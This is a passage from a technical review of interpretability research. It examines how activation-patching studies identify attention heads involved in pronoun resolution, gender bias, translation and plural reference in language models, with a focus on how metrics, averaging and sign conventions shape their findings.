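Swapping the output of one head at a time, Yamakoshi and colleagues found significant effects for 23 of the 64 heads in at least one layer and position, after correcting for the number of tests. With a stricter threshold of p < 0.001, 11 heads remained. They then swapped queries, keys and values separately to see what information each head moved and where. Five heads represent the main steps:

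| Head | What they swapped | Layer | t | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | value at the context word | 6 | 4.9 | moves information from the context word to other words |
| 8 | value at the context word | 10 | 6.1 | moves information from the context word to other words |
| 45 | output at the nouns | 8 | 6.9 | brings that information to the nouns |
| 53 | output at the nouns | 11 | 7.1 | brings that information to the nouns |
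| 60 | key at the nouns | 11 | 8.0 | makes the mask attend to one of the nouns |

The t value is the average effect divided by its standard error, so it measures how reliable an effect is rather than how large.

Head 60 has the clearest role. Keys determine how much attention a token receives, so if swapping the nouns' keys changes the answer, the answer probably depends on which noun the mask token attends to. The keys must therefore depend on the context word by the last layer.

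The earlier steps are less certain. The quoted effect of head 8 is in layer 10, two layers after head 45 acts on the nouns, so that effect can't be the source of what head 45 delivers to them. Head 8 may also act earlier, since swapping its output at the comma around layer 8 affects the answer in the phone-call sentence. Head 11 acts in layer 6, so it fits the proposed order whether or not head 8 acts earlier.

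Yamakoshi and colleagues inferred the links between the heads from the positions and layers at which swaps have an effect. They didn't test the links experimentally, and they call the result preliminary. Path patching could test a link directly, for example by letting a change in head 11's output reach only head 45. If the model's answer didn't change, the two heads would belong to separate routes.

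Head 8 plays a different role in the syntax condition, where it mainly moves information from the verb to the mask. To compare the conditions across all heads, Yamakoshi and colleagues marked each combination of head, layer and position as significant in the context condition, the syntax condition, or both. Effects found only in the context condition tend to occur in earlier layers, especially at the rest of the sentence, while effects found only in the syntax condition are mostly at the mask.

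This comparison exaggerates the contrast if many effects are close to the threshold. With a threshold of 4.3, a head with t values of 4.5 and 4.1 in the two conditions would count as specific to context, even though the two results are almost the same. Testing the difference between the conditions for each head would avoid this problem. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe the pattern as highly exploratory.

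Some independent evidence suggests that a small number of heads matter for Winograd sentences. Yandex Research's *A few attention heads for reasoning in multiple languages* reports that the same heads encode the relevant knowledge in different languages. That analysis doesn't involve swaps, so it can't show whether a head supports or opposes the answer.

### What the synonym control can detect

Swapping activations between synonym sentences had no significant effect in any layer. Yamakoshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the other results don't come from ALBERT responding to particular words regardless of their meaning. But their way of averaging makes a null result likely even if ALBERT does respond to words this way.

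In the context condition, the two sentences have different correct referents. In the synonym condition they have the same one, and this changes what the average measures. Suppose the log odds of George over Paul are 1.0 with "accessible" and 1.6 with "available". Swapping the adjective's vector before the first layer then gives:

| Sentence | Before | After | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| accessible | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
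| available | 1.6 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Average | | | 0 |

The average would be zero for any two values. For components in later layers, it is half the interaction, so it is zero whenever the two directions of the swap mirror each other. This assumes that the researchers scored both sentences by their correct referent, as their formula specifies. If they instead treated each noun as correct in turn, as in the context condition, the average would show a difference only if the original words favoured the correct referent consistently more, or consistently less, than their synonyms did.

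With the formula's scoring, the control can still detect general damage, because damage that lowers the odds of the correct referent in both sentences doesn't cancel out. Averaging the absolute sizes of the effects and comparing them with those in the context condition would be a better test of sensitivity to particular words.

### How signs and averages enter

Each published effect for the context condition is an average over both swaps in a pair and then over pairs. The layer results for the rest of the sentence also combine several tokens. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that the important tokens differ from sentence to sentence, so a strong effect at one comma may contribute little to the combined result if the words around it have no effect.

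The choice of pairs determines which sign to expect. From the accuracy figures, we can divide the 200 pairs into three groups:

| ALBERT's answers | Pairs | Sign for a component that carries the context word's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both sentences | 63 | positive |
| Same noun in both, but the odds shift in the right direction | 100 | positive |
| The odds shift in the wrong direction | 37 | negative |

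The main results cover 58 of the 63 pairs in the first row of the table. An appendix figure repeats the layer analysis for wrongly answered pairs, divided into five groups by which noun the model prefers in each sentence and which way the odds shift. Two of these groups make up the second row, and their results resemble the main ones. The other three make up the last row.

According to the caption, the sign "is flipped" for these last three groups. The flip follows from the formula. If a model assigns Paul a higher probability with "available" than with "successful", giving it the wrong adjective improves its answer, so the adjective's own effect is negative. Any head that passes along the adjective's influence will tend to have a negative effect too.

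A negative effect thus means something different here than it does for the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2, which reduce the model's preference for the correct answer when the rest of the model favors it. In the 37 failed pairs, a head with a negative effect may be performing the same function as in the successful pairs, while another component processes its output incorrectly. A head that counteracted the mistake would have a positive effect.

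Averaging across the groups would hide differences between them. If a head had an effect of +1 on the 163 pairs in the first two rows and −1 on the other 37, its average would be +0.63. Restricting the analysis to correct answers avoids this, but the head results then can't explain ALBERT's mistakes. The appendix analyses the failed pairs only by layer, so it doesn't show whether the same heads are active in them.

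Yamakoshi and colleagues don't name any head with a reliably negative effect, and all the results they quote for individual heads are positive. The appendix plots the average effect of every head in every layer, with 95% confidence intervals, but the captions don't mention opposing heads either. The only negative t value in the text (−5.4) comes from comparing the mask with the nouns and doesn't indicate an opposing head. The count of 23 heads doesn't show whether any have negative effects, because an effect can differ significantly from zero in either direction.

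For each layer of RoBERTa, the published plots show only the head with the highest t value, which is the most reliably positive one. An opposing head could therefore appear only if every head in its layer were opposing.

Even the five highlighted heads probably don't support the correct noun in every sentence, since a head with a significant positive average effect can still have a negative effect on many pairs. Head 11 has a t value of 4.9 over 58 pairs, so its average effect is 0.64 standard deviations above zero. If the effects followed a bell curve, head 11 would have a negative effect on about a quarter of the pairs, and head 60, with a t value of 8.0, on about one in seven. These are rough estimates because the real distribution may have a different shape.

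### Situation model or lexical shortcut

Yamakoshi and colleagues raise an alternative explanation, that the heads they found might carry simple associations between words. If a sentence ends with "___ was tasty", a model can prefer "pie" to "boat" without using the beginning of the sentence.

As precautions, they used the part of WinoGrande from which the algorithm had removed easy cases, and they ran their own check on the 200 pairs. For each sentence, they compared the context word's initial vector with the vectors of the two nouns and chose the more similar noun. This method got both sentences right in 15.5% of pairs when they measured similarity by correlation and in 16.5% when they used distance. The method solved 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved.

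That is about the rate expected if ALBERT's successes had nothing to do with this shortcut, since 15.5% of 63 is 9.8. Similar initial vectors therefore don't explain why the model solves some pairs and not others. However, this check can miss associations stored in later layers, where a model can learn that pies are tasty without giving "pie" and "tasty" similar initial vectors. A stricter test would give ALBERT only the final clause, with the two nouns as options, and exclude every pair it could still solve.

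The "tasty pie" objection doesn't apply to the phone-call sentence, because neither name has any connection with success. But a model could take a different shortcut by learning that in "X tried to ... but wasn't successful", the unsuccessful person is usually X. It could apply this rule without representing a phone call. Whether such a rule counts as a small situation model depends partly on how we define the term. Yamakoshi and colleagues accept that an extremely minimal model may be enough for this task, since resolving the pronoun requires only a few facts about the situation.

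The syntax condition shows that ALBERT handles grammatical agreement differently from cues that depend on meaning. It doesn't show whether ALBERT uses word associations or a situation model, because both depend on meaning and could use the longer route through the rest of the sentence. A control in which a word association alone identified the referent would separate the two explanations better.

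Results from other models give some reason to suspect shortcuts. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the sentences of the WinoGrande validation set so that the blank came at the end, then tested models from several families. Every model did worse on the new versions. The largest Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%, and on 100 sentences from the original Winograd challenge it fell from 88% to 66%.

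Memorisation may explain part of the larger fall, because many sentences from the original challenge are in the texts used to train language models. It explains little of the fall on WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues found only 22 of the 1,267 validation sentences in a public copy of Llama 1's training data, and the Llama 1 models didn't do significantly better on those. They suspect that regularities in the dataset explain the fall instead. Some of the fall may also come from a change they had to make in the scoring. They compared the probabilities of the words after the blank in the original sentences, but the probabilities of the two nouns in the rewritten ones.

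Yamakoshi and colleagues are suitably cautious in their published abstract. In one version, they write that the results suggest pathways through which situation models "are constructed", and in the conference proceedings they write "may be constructed".

### What single swaps miscount

Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that swapping one head at a time attributes separate contributions to heads that work only together, and can miss heads that can replace one another.

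Averaging the two directions helps if only two heads can replace each other, since both inputs of an OR gate have a positive average effect. With three heads, each can have an average effect of zero even though together they determine the answer. Suppose each head supports one noun, and the model picks the noun that most heads support. Replacing one head's output changes the count from 3–0 to 2–1, so the answer stays the same in both sentences. In a real model the log odds would probably shift a little, but perhaps not enough to reach significance with 58 pairs.

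The list of 23 heads is therefore incomplete, and it may include heads that aren't needed. Yamakoshi and colleagues don't report a faithfulness test, which would swap everything except these heads, so it is unclear how much of ALBERT's performance the heads explain.

### What the two directions would add

Reporting the swaps separately could show which heads change sign within a pair and how ALBERT handles a default preference. Suppose ALBERT resolves "he" to Paul by default, but any one of several heads can switch the answer to George. Inserting one such head's activation from the "available" sentence into the "successful" sentence would then have a large effect. The opposite swap would have little effect because the other heads would still favor George, and averaging the two effects would hide this difference.

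Averaging separately over sentences where the first noun is correct and sentences where the second is correct would show whether a head's importance depends on the correct noun's position. It would also reveal the opposite effects that cancel in the synonym control. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how models interpret computer code, lists the choice of source and destination prompts among the decisions that affect patching results.

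Yamakoshi's public repository, *situation-models*, contains the sentences and the intervention code, so a researcher would only have to rerun the analysis and keep both scores.

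## Gendered and plural pronouns

Many pronoun prompts have no single correct answer, unlike Winograd pairs, where the context word determines which noun the pronoun refers to. "The nurse said that" can continue with "he" or "she", and a man who sees Mary and her sister can wave at "them" or at "her". Patching works the same way on these prompts, but the researcher has to choose which continuation counts as positive. A component's effect is then positive if it pushes the model towards that continuation and negative if it pushes the model away from it, and the chosen continuation needn't be the right one.

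### Stereotypes in place of correct answers

Vig and colleagues used stereotypes as the reference point. For a prompt u, they measured

y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical continuation) / P(stereotypical continuation)

For "The nurse said that", this is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". They then changed one word and computed three effects. With M for the component,

total effect = y(changed) / y(original) − 1

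direct effect = y(changed, M(original)) / y(original) − 1

indirect effect = y(original, M(changed)) / y(original) − 1

Each effect is an average over prompts. The indirect effect comes from patching in one direction, with an activation from the changed prompt inserted into the run on the original. A positive value means that the new activation made the anti-stereotypical continuation relatively more likely, so the original activation favoured the stereotype more than the new one did.

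To study neurons, they combined 17 templates such as "The nurse said that" with 169 professions. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". The effect of this swap includes more than bias, because "he" is the correct pronoun for "man". In the example from the first section, the ratio rises from 0.14 for "nurse" to 13.1 for "man". A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse" and still show a total effect of 12.1. On a log scale, more than half of the change comes from the meaning of "man" and the rest from the stereotype about nurses. A neuron with a positive effect may therefore carry ordinary knowledge about gender that the model needs elsewhere.

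The prompts for attention heads avoid most of this problem. They come from WinoBias and Winogender, two sets of Winograd-style sentences about people in various occupations. One WinoBias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" should make little difference to an unbiased model, since either person could be a man or a woman. If the change makes "was screaming" more likely, the model is probably using the stereotype that farmers are men. The model could also associate "he" with screaming regardless of the occupations, and Vig and colleagues mention such associations as a possible source of the direct effect.

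### The heads and neurons that carried the effect

In GPT-2 small, the heads with large indirect effects on WinoBias are mostly in the middle layers. When Vig and colleagues chose heads one at a time for their joint effect, the first six were all in layers 4 and 5. They patched only the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, not the heads' full outputs. The three strongest heads attend to different places:

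| Head | Where the pronoun attends |
|---|---|
| 5.10 | the person who fits the stereotype (the nurse for "she", the farmer for "he") |
| 5.8 | the words after that person |
| 4.6 | the person who doesn't fit the stereotype |

Heads 4.6 and 5.10 attend to opposite people, yet both rank among the heads with the largest indirect effects. What a head attends to therefore doesn't reliably indicate the sign of its effect. Vig and colleagues also report that adding many of the heads to the group reduces the joint effect, but they don't describe these heads.

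The neurons with the largest effects are in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. Patching about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small is enough to match the effect of patching all of them. Patching all neurons together gives an effect of 112.3, while their separate effects add up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but some of the gap comes from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each raise the odds by 4%, their separate effects add up to 4.0. Together they multiply the odds by about 50, which is an effect of 49, even though none of them changes what another does. Adding up changes in log odds would avoid this problem.

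The total effect averages 112.3 overall, but it is 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female professions are more strongly stereotyped.

The WinoBias results exclude prompts with a negative total effect and the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest positive effects. This left 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 small, which implies that about 44 had a negative total effect. On those 44, changing the pronoun moved the model against the stereotype, so a head that passed on the pronoun's influence would tend to have a negative effect, as in the Winograd pairs that ALBERT gets wrong. This filtering makes the signs easier to interpret but more than doubles the average total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249.

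Vig and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other metrics and found similar patterns. Two of these metrics measure only how far the probabilities move, so they can confirm the size of an effect but not its sign.

### Why the two directions nearly agreed

To split the total effect into direct and indirect parts, Vig and colleagues needed the two directions of a patch to have equal effects:

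y(changed) − y(changed, M(original)) = y(original, M(changed)) − y(original)

They checked this for every head and every WinoBias prompt. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two sides were nearly equal on average. The fit explained 78% of the variation, so the two sides could still differ in individual cases. In the most extreme case, which they left out of the plot, one side was 1.07 and the other 0.60.

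Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this agreement to the closeness of the prompts, which differ only in "she" or "he". Yet in their gender-bias test, the rank correlation between the directions was only 0.603. The two findings are compatible because most heads have small effects, so slight differences can reorder them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also patched whole head outputs, which can change more than the attention weights do.

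Whether an interaction appears also depends on the metric. Suppose a head's activation from the "man" prompt doubles the odds of "he" wherever it appears. Inserting it into the "nurse" prompt raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, a change of 0.14. Replacing it in the "man" prompt lowers the ratio from 13.1 to 6.55, a change of 6.55. In log odds, both changes have a size of 0.69, and there is no interaction. On WinoBias the ratio changes by only about 25% on average, so the two scales give similar results. The assumption of no interaction may be reasonable there and still fail badly for the profession prompts.

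### Changing the heads to reduce bias

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues searched GPT-2 small again with a larger set of profession prompts. Three search methods agreed on five of their top ten heads, and most of the selected heads were in the last four layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Vig and colleagues' earlier one because of the prompts, since Vig and colleagues had used WinoBias to find heads. A model may need some heads to connect a pronoun with a person and others to carry a profession's gender to the end of the prompt.

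They trained the selected heads further on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, rather than removing the heads. The table shows the percentage improvement over the original model for heads chosen by their own method, DiffMask+, and for two comparisons.

| What they trained | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | WinoBias | Gender agreement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected heads | +4.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 | −17.5 |
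| Ten random heads | −0.2 | +1.9 | +0.2 | −17.0 |
| Whole model | −1.4 | +4.6 | +1.2 | −44.2 |

Training the selected heads reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other, and left gender agreement between pronouns and nouns intact. On WinoBias, however, the small improvement wasn't statistically reliable and was no better than the improvement from training random heads. The WinoBias score counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical pronoun than to the other one, so it doesn't test pronoun resolution.

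Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, compared removing whole heads with a narrower change. The method, ROBIN, finds four directions in each selected head's output that vary most when a pronoun changes gender, and removes only those. The bias measure is the average absolute difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. With 20 heads changed, the results were:

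| Model | Gap before | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Language-modelling loss before | Loss, heads zeroed | Loss, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

The different ways of ranking heads mostly selected the same ones, so the smaller loss under ROBIN probably comes from preserving the rest of each head's output.

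A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less bias. If a change lowered the probability of "he" from 0.6 to 0.06 and that of "she" from 0.2 to 0.02, the gap would fall from 40 percentage points to 4, but "he" would still be three times as likely. The gap is also unsigned, so it doesn't show whether the model prefers the stereotypical pronoun or the other one. Jahan used the same dataset to choose the heads, estimate the directions and measure the gap. Jahan presents ROBIN as a way to find candidate locations, not as a causal explanation.

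Neither study measured whether the altered models still connect pronouns to the right people. Jahan's score for GPT-2 couldn't measure this, because it uses only the words before the pronoun, and the words that identify the referent often come after it. It is therefore unclear whether changing these heads reduces bias without harming pronoun resolution.

### Translation and the masculine default

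English nouns like "housekeeper" leave gender open, but a pronoun can determine which gendered form is correct in translation. In one test sentence, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because she helped clean the room". An Italian translation must use a feminine form for the housekeeper, or a masculine one if the pronoun is "he". Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, tested models trained for translation on 1,582 such pairs of "she" and "he" sentences. The best model, TowerPlus, translated both sentences correctly in 64% to 87% of pairs, depending on the target language. When the pronoun didn't indicate gender, TowerPlus still chose masculine forms about 90% of the time.

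Manna and colleagues ranked heads by how much they attend to the pronoun while the model writes the article and noun for the profession. Using only pairs that the model had translated correctly, they set the outputs of up to 20 top heads to zero and measured the probability of the correct article. As a control, they also removed random heads. Removing the top heads greatly lowered the probability for feminine forms but hardly changed it for masculine ones. They suggest that these heads correct a masculine default when the context requires a feminine form.

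This can happen even if the heads also respond to "he". In an invented example where the masculine and feminine articles are the only options, the model's default log odds favour the masculine article by 2.0, and the heads add 3.0 after "he" and subtract 3.0 after "she".

| Pronoun | Log odds of masculine | P(correct article) | P(correct article) without the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
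| she | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Removing the heads changes the log odds by 3.0 in both sentences, but the probability of the correct article falls by 0.11 after "he" and by 0.61 after "she". Manna and colleagues have other evidence of a difference, since the models attend more strongly to feminine pronouns. Swapping activations between the two sentences and measuring log odds would show whether the heads' contributions also differ.

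An average over both genders would hide the asymmetry entirely. In the example, it would show a drop of 0.36, which describes neither sentence.

Masculine defaults also occur outside translation. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B leans strongly towards male pronouns on WinoBias sentences in which the grammar determines who the pronoun refers to.

### Three pronouns in competition

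*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models keep using the pronoun that a text has given a person. Suppose a text calls a technician "they", then calls a customer "she", and continues with "The technician said that". The correct pronoun is "they". A model that repeats the most recent pronoun would output "she", and one that follows stereotypes about technicians would output "he".

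With three candidate pronouns, the choice of wrong answer affects the sign of a component's effect, as it does in multiple-choice questions. A component that promotes "she" has a negative effect on "they" when the wrong answer is "she", but no effect when it is "he".

Trinley and colleagues found directions in the residual stream that could carry each of the three influences. They predicted the models' pronoun probabilities from a weighted combination of the influences. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictions scored between 0.915 and 0.995 across ten models. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out both the latest pronoun and the stereotype lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.700, while leaving out the link between the technician and "they" made no difference. The models seem to rely heavily on shortcuts, although a good fit can't rule out other explanations.

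To find the heads involved, they patched from one prompt to another that contained the same sentences in a different order, and measured

score = log P(pronoun) after the patch − log P(pronoun) before it

They selected the highest-scoring heads in two experiments, then set them to zero on 50 new examples. Heads from the first experiment, which they describe as retrieving a person's own pronoun, were important in most models. Zeroing 11 of them lowered OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16.

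In the second experiment, Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that copy the latest pronoun. Removing one selected head from Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Removing 21 heads from Llama-3.1-8B raised it from 0.48 to 0.76, though the same table lists the gain as 0.40 rather than 0.28. Removing random heads slightly lowered accuracy in both models. The selected heads therefore made the correct pronoun less likely, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that two ways of copying compete.

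The labels for the heads are less well supported than the ablation results. In the second experiment, the latest pronoun is "he" in the source prompt and "she" in the prompt that receives the patch, and the score tracks "she". A head that copied the latest pronoun would carry over "he" and make "she" less likely, so its score should be negative, yet the researchers chose the heads with the highest scores. The first experiment has a similar problem, because a head that always retrieved the technician's pronoun would behave much the same in both orders and score near zero. Without a clearer account of the scoring, the results are better evidence that these heads matter than of what they copy.

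### Choosing between "them" and "her"

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) uses two sets of 300 sentence beginnings. In the first set, John sees "Mary and her sister", and the text breaks off after "he waved at", so the model must supply the next word. The second set replaces the sister with a bike.

The "sister" prompt allows "them" or "her", and "her" could mean either woman. The "bike" prompt calls for "her", since people don't usually wave at bikes. Dang and colleagues kept only the "sister" prompts for which the model ranked "them" above "her". The main model was Qwen3-1.7B.

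They chose these pairs after checking what affects the model's preference. "Them" was most likely after two names joined by "and", somewhat less likely after a name and a relative, and much less likely after a name and an object. Using "with" instead of "and" also made "them" less likely. Experiments with people have found similar preferences.

The researchers then put activations from the "bike" prompt into the "sister" prompt. In a second version, the activations came from a prompt that kept the sister but had "with" in place of "and". In both versions they measured

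score = 100 × [P(them) after − P(them) before] / P(them) before

A negative score means that the original activation supported "them". It doesn't mean that the activation supported a correct answer, because "her" would also have been acceptable.

The attention heads in layer 23 were the only ones whose layer had a direct effect on the prediction. Dang and colleagues traced the influence back from there to earlier heads and inspected what each one attends to:

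| Head | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 (L23H12, L23H13) | select the pronoun | attend to Mary and the sister before "them", but mainly to Mary in the "bike" prompt |
| Layer 17, head 9 (L17H9) | groups the two people | attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but not to "bike" |
| Layer 13, head 6 (L13H6) | links pronouns to earlier mentions | attends from "he" to John and from "her" to Mary |

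Patching gives causal evidence that the heads matter, but the evidence for their roles comes largely from attention patterns. Attention correlates strongly with pronoun choice (0.78 for L23H12 and 0.77 for L23H13). However, the correlation seems to be calculated across the "sister" and "bike" prompts together, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two sets. A correlation within each set would be stronger evidence that attention tracks the choice.

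Dang and colleagues patched the selection heads' keys and values at "sister" and their queries at the final word to see how these heads receive their information. Changing the keys or values greatly reduced the probability of "them", but changing the queries had no effect. Information about whether Mary and the other item form a group therefore reaches these heads from the second item. L17H9 had the strongest influence on the values at "sister".

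Queries may still matter for choosing a pronoun. Both prompts end in "he waved at", so the final word may produce the same query in each, in effect a search for someone to wave at, and patching can't detect what the prompts share. The comparison may also be uneven because Qwen3-1.7B has 16 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Under the usual arrangement, heads 12 and 13 share one set, so patching that set changes both heads, while patching one head's query changes only that head.

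### What the plural study leaves out

Dang and colleagues patched only into the "sister" prompt, where the model already prefers "them", so their search can miss heads that can replace one another, like the inputs of an OR gate. Patching a head's "sister" activation into the "bike" or "with" prompt would show whether that activation is enough to create the preference.

The metric makes opposition harder to see. If "them" starts at a probability of 0.6, its score can fall to −100 but can't rise above +67. A fall also doesn't show which word gained probability, which could be "her", "him" or "the". The logit difference between "them" and "her" would remove the limit and compare "them" with a specific competitor.

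The researchers selected the heads for which the intervention lowered the probability of "them" the most. This rule would exclude a head that normally promoted "her", because its score would be positive. Such a head could have a useful function, such as keeping Mary available as a single referent. The published map of effects includes heads with positive and negative scores, but the circuit includes only those that support the plural. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, even though a late MLP strongly affects the probability of "them".

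The attention patterns recur in Qwen3-0.6B, GPT-2 medium and a second sentence template, which makes the proposed roles more credible for phrases like "Mary and her sister". The study didn't test texts that mention the two people in separate places, so it's unclear whether the roles apply there.

### The studies side by side

The next table compares the pronoun studies, with the Winograd study included for reference.

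| Study | Model | Prompt pair | Metric | Direction | Meaning of a positive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, neurons | GPT-2 and others | nurse / man | relative change in anti-stereotypical odds | gendered word into profession prompt | the original activation leaned more towards the stereotype |
| Vig and colleagues, heads | GPT-2 and others | she / he | relative change in anti-stereotypical odds | swapped pronoun into original prompt, with a check of the reverse | the head passes on the pronoun's stereotyped influence |
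| Chintam and colleagues, mediation analysis | GPT-2 small | nurse / man | relative change in anti-stereotypical odds | gendered word into profession prompt | the original activation leaned more towards the stereotype |
| Jahan | BERT, GPT-2 and smaller versions | he / she | absolute gap between the pronouns' probabilities | removal of heads or directions | the gap has no direction |
| Manna and colleagues | three translation models | he / she | probability of the correct article | removal of heads | a rise after removal would mark opposition |
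| Trinley and colleagues, head search | six models, 1 to 13 billion parameters | same sentences, different order | change in one pronoun's log probability | clean into corrupted | the inserted activation favours that pronoun more |
| Dang and colleagues | mainly Qwen3-1.7B | sister / bike, or "and" / "with" | percentage change in P(them) | "bike" or "with" prompt into "sister" prompt | the original activation opposed "them" |
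| Yamakoshi and colleagues | mainly ALBERT | successful / available | log odds of the correct noun | both, averaged | the original activation supported the correct noun |

A list of "positive heads" compiled from these studies would be meaningless because it would combine heads that transmit a stereotype, heads that make a plural less likely and heads that support the correct noun. Converting every score to log odds between two named continuations would make the signs comparable, but the researcher would still have to say which continuation is correct, if either is.
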